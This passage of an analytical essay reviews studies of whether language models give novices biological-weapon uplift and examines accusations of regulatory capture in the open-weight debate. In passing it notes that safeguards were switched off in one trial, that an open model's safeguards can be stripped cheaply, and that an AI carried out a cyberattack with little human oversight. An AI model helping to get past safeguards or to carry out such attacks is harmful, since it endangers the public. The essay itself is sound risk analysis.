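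Zhang and colleagues also wrote that 89.6% of participants with access to models reported little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the safeguards. If closed models' safeguards are that weak, releasing an equally capable open-weight model adds little risk. But the body of the paper describes these participants as giving no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than participants saying they had none. They were also answering test questions, and models may be more likely to help with those than with an openly stated plan to hurt people.

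### RAND's 2025 reassessment

RAND also published a paper with a very different message from its 2024 report. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long conversations with three 2024 models: the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and the closed ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure, and argued that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

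Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as recognising healthy cells by sight. They argued that words can convey more of it than safety assessments assume, and gave the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

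Brent and McKelvey's paper does not overturn the earlier RAND result from Mouton and colleagues, who asked whether teams wrote better plans with a model. Brent and McKelvey asked whether models could supply correct instructions, and they had no control group to show what a novice would have managed without a model. Their most relevant finding for open weights is that Llama could supply correct instructions as well as the two closed models.

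### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the tacit-knowledge question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, without instructions or help from staff. Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the study but had no authority over its design.

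Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which was another null result (p = 0.759). The study again had less power than its designers wanted, because they had expected success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

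People with models did better on the less demanding measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

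Written tests and laboratory work therefore give different estimates of how much a novice gains. Differences between the models can't explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues used largely the same ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. An obvious reason is that physical work requires hands-on skill. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

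But the models also often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts for SecureBio and RAND and found frequent incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift, though beginners might still be unable to follow the better advice.

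Scientists at SecureBio doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support them, since more than half of the novices without a model learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. An earlier Anthropic pilot with eight people also found no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well at its basic tasks. Yet about 93% of Active Site's control group failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts.

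These results matter more for open weights now than when the trials took place. CAISI estimates that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched the overall performance of the closed models of August 2025, which Active Site's participants used. An altered open-weight model might therefore give a novice about as much help as that trial found. The trial does not show how much of that help a novice could get from a closed model with its safeguards on. Subtracting Zhang and colleagues' result, which mostly left safeguards in place, from Anthropic's, which removed them, would not show this either, because the two studies used different people, tasks and scoring.

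## How each side used the findings to judge sincerity

In the dispute over open weights, people often use evidence about the danger to judge whether a speaker is sincere. If a study finds little risk, they conclude that the people who warned of it were protecting a business. This conflates four questions: whether a claim is true, whether the evidence at the time supported it, whether the speaker believed it, and whether the speaker profited from it.

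The answers can differ for a single claim. The MIT hackathon team predicted that future models would be dangerous. So far the prediction looks right about what models know, although the team's own experiment did little to support it. The team had no model to sell, and a co-author's public concession about the missing control group makes it easier to believe that they meant what they wrote.

### The accusations of 2023 and 2025

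Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open-weight models, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking rules that would serve their own firms. In a post that DailyAI dates to 29 October 2023, he wrote that they "are attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (quoted in Futurism). Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar charge in an interview that SiliconANGLE (2023) reported two days later. He said that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were creating fear of human extinction to get AI licensing laws.

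Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who had given such warnings, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. But LeCun accused the companies of scheming, not the scientists. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open models.

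The critics' best evidence came from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for its retreat from openness. He also said that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Sutskever thus volunteered both OpenAI's commercial motive for secrecy and a fear about safety, and having the motive doesn't mean the fear was insincere.

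Two further charges came in autumn 2025. On 14 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation. In November, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher rules. LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into regulating open models out of the market, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

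Ng was talking about extinction, Sacks about state laws and LeCun, in 2025, about a report on hacking. None of these charges was about the biological trials. The 2023 accusations came before RAND and OpenAI published their null results, so they can't have been based on those results.

Regulatory capture doesn't require anyone to be insincere. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company that truly fears open models could still capture a regulator, and a cynical company could lobby for a rule that the public needs. In 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, the researchers found that most experts worried about industry weakening regulation, whereas Ng and LeCun worried about industry demanding too much of it. The researchers also doubted the sincerity of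 some companies' accusations of capture, citing a post by LeCun as one example.

### "Propaganda or Science" and the funding dispute

The most detailed case against the biological warnings was *Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), who followed every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn held that a useful study would show that a model gives people information they could not easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what stops them from making a weapon.

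None of the citations met that standard. The best were statements from Anthropic, which reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models but published only its conclusions. Another citation was an essay that described the risks as "still largely speculative". In the main experiment, students without graduate training in science questioned chatbots about pandemics, but no group used only a search engine. Other policy papers cited the same experiment. The MIT hackathon paper, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, also lacked such a group. A later version said that the extra training on virology papers had made no real difference, but 1a3orn complained that it described no experiment to show this.

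1a3orn then looked at who had funded the research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement, had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked, $77,000 to the essay's author, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn offered two explanations. The foundation might have sincerely wanted an answer but, through an oversight, funded studies that could not provide one. Or it might have wanted research just good enough for a footnote in a paper calling for a ban, and got it.

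The criticism of the evidence is sound whether the researchers were careless or cynical. But the missing control group doesn't show which they were, because either kind of researcher could have left it out.

Several people replied, including some who accepted the criticism of the studies. Most often they said that the warnings concerned future models. The Centre's paper says in a footnote that its authors "do not claim that existing models are already too risky", and it does not recommend banning them. This answers the charge that the paper made a false claim about 2023, but it doesn't excuse citing weak experiments on current models as support for the warnings. Not everyone was so careful. One commenter said that an author of the hackathon paper had just claimed that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

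The commercial-moat explanation also doesn't fit many of those who gave warnings. The Center for Health Security (2024), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, told the US government that open models' current biological capabilities were "a poor proxy for future capabilities". It sells no models, and nonprofits like it don't lose customers when somebody publishes weights, though alarming findings may attract grants and attention.

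Some biosecurity researchers said they had better evidence but could not publish it because the details would help an attacker. That may well be true, but someone with no such evidence could say the same thing. Critics replied that anyone who wants laws passed based on secret evidence should at least let trusted opponents examine it.

There is more direct evidence against the funding argument. A commenter who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for. The foundation had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, one of whose researchers wrote a paper that 1a3orn cited approvingly for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological weapon. Open Philanthropy also gave grants to RAND in 2023. Those grants may not have paid for the attack-planning exercise,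 but RAND later published a null result that was inconvenient for anyone campaigning against open weights. If the foundation was paying for a conclusion, it did not reliably get it. It could still have influenced the field, without anyone lying, by choosing researchers who already shared its worries.

### What people made of the null results

OpenAI was among the first to use its own study in the policy debate. In its comment to the NTIA's consultation on open weights, OpenAI wrote that the study had "concluded that it [GPT-4] poses no significant marginal risk". The study had reported "at most a mild uplift", which was not statistically significant, and OpenAI presented this as a finding of safety.

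The NTIA went further in its July 2024 report, stating that "[n]o current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on these tasks compared with information on the internet. Two small trials could not establish that. Public Knowledge then praised the agency for concluding that concrete evidence did not support many of the "purported justifications" for restrictions. The word "purported" suggests that the justifications were pretexts, but a lack of evidence for a restriction doesn't show that its supporters were insincere.

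The OpenAI study also gave people a reason to suspect the company of the opposite fault, understating risk. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, and a finding that the product was safe helped it with customers and regulators. Marcus wrote that the company had analysed its data in a way that underreported the risk, "deliberately or not", and guessed that it was not deliberate. OpenAI printed the less comfortable result in a footnote, and Marcus based much of his case on it. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company set on hiding the effect could have left the footnote out.

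The null result therefore helped OpenAI commercially by making GPT-4 look safe to sell, but hurt it by weakening the case for restricting competing open-weight models. If the study had found a large uplift, a suspicious reader could have called that self-serving too, because it would have strengthened the case for restricting those competitors. Since the same accusation could be made after either result, the null result is not evidence for it.

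### The interests of those who favour openness

Advocates of open weights have their own interests. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested in 2023 that Meta might want other developers to build on its models as a standard, and to earn money from additional services, as Google had done with Android. The article still treated LeCun as sincere, because a researcher as prominent as him could choose his employer. That is a fair point, but it would apply equally to well-known scientists at closed companies.

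The marginal-risk framework raises the same issue, because seven of its 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla AI, GitHub, the Open Source Initiative or EleutherAI, all of which develop, host or promote open software or models. Kapoor and colleagues stated that their views did not necessarily reflect those of their employers. Their affiliations are a reason to check whether the framework requires more evidence from one side. To some extent it does, since critics of openness must prove an added risk and there is no equivalent test for the benefits. But the authors also judged the marginal risk of fake intimate images considerable, which was awkward for co-authors whose organisations promoted open models.

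One co-author went further than the paper's text supports. In the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, he hoped for a debate based on "science and today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". The co-authors do ask for evidence in the paper, but they also expected the risk to change as models improved. Excluding future scenarios would leave out most of what worried the biosecurity researchers.

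Commercial interests were easier to see in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, wrote that she was not persuaded by the companies' moral arguments. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit, another signatory, builds its service on other companies' models, so it benefits when they are cheap.

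OpenAI and Google then signed too, although both sell closed models and a ban would have removed some of their competitors. Forlini suggested that OpenAI might fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. She may be right, but observers can find a selfish motive for supporting a ban and another for opposing it, so finding one is very weak evidence of what anyone believes.

### When a finding can reveal a motive

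A finding about risk changes the odds that a speaker was sincere only if sincere and insincere speakers would have acted differently. This example uses invented numbers. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain company would believe a warning it gives about open weights. The company gives the warning, and a trial later finds no significant uplift. Before the trial, a sincere company and an insincere one might each have been 80% likely to give the warning, one out of worry and the other for profit. The chance that the company is sincere is then:

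(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 50%

The trial may change the observer's opinion of the danger, but it gives no reason to change their opinion of the company.

The answer is different if the company ran the trial itself and knew the result before it spoke. A sincere company would then be much less likely to give the warning, say 20%, while an insincere one would give it as readily as before:

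(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

This assumes that the warning was about the models in the trial. If it was about future models, a sincere company might still give it 60% of the time, and the chance that the company was sincere would fall only to about 43%. So how much can be inferred about a company's sincerity from a null result depends partly on whether its warning concerned current or future models, which is disputed.

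The first calculation fits the warnings of October 2023 most closely, because RAND and OpenAI did not publish their findings until January 2024. By the same reasoning, the larger gains that Anthropic and others measured later do not show that people who dismissed the danger in 2023 were lying.

### Conduct that is more telling

People's actions should reveal more about their sincerity when honesty works against their interests. Hinton gave up a job at Google. Anthropic's record is longer and harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes how the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a fight over using its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. This suggests that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles, although that fight had nothing to do with open weights. But Axios also argues that the company's caution helped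 it take the lead, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Restraint is weaker evidence of sincerity if it attracts customers instead of only losing them.

Another episode from that summer suggests the opposite. The White House flagged a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, and the company disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced two of its models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic may have been right about the vulnerability, but it did not take the models offline voluntarily. And although it often warns about AI, it had argued that a danger in its own product was smaller than officials thought.

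Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Sacks and others accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using such models would protect US AI companies from competition, but argued against it because criminals and hostile states would ignore it.

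That is some evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, since a company that cared only about limiting competition could have supported the ban or kept quiet. The evidence isn't strong, because Amodei gave up little by posting it and did so after days of public pressure. He also asked for tighter limits on selling chips to China and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Both would slow the Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. Finally, he asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This would burden Anthropic too, though developers of open-weight models might find the tests harder to pass because users can remove the model's safeguards.

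Sincerity can also be judged by whether a position changes when the interests behind it do. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and TechCentral.ie reports that he went on arguing for open models afterwards. His view therefore didn't depend on his salary from Meta. He still has a commercial interest, because his new company, AMI Labs, is developing a different kind of AI from the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, as The Decoder points out. OpenAI's chief scientist called open-sourcing unwise in 2023, but the company released gpt-oss in 2025 and signed the letter in 2026. Its tests of gpt-oss gave it a safety reason to change its mind about that model, but the change also suited it commercially because it faced cheap Chinese rivals.

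Publishing data is more useful than professing good faith, particularly when the data could embarrass the publisher. In 2023 Anthropic asked readers to trust its summary of experts' findings. By 2025 it was reporting a control group's scores, which exposed the flaw in its own upper threshold. Publishing accurate data doesn't prove sincerity, since an insincere company could do it too, but it lets outsiders evaluate a safety claim without first deciding whether the company is sincere.

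### A warning from people who sell no models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by its chair, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China. The two chairs warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. They also wrote that the newest model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and that an attacker could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

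Neither chair sells an AI model, and their proposals don't look like an attempt to protect closed models in general. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They objected mainly to who had made the models, and they have political reasons to be seen as tough on China.

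The chairs were more independent than their evidence. They consulted frontier AI developers, and the comparison with Mythos Preview came from an American developer that the foreword does not name and that presumably competes with Zhipu. They also cited NIST, the US government's standards institute, which had called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. Readers can rely on NIST's assessment without first deciding whether to trust a competitor.
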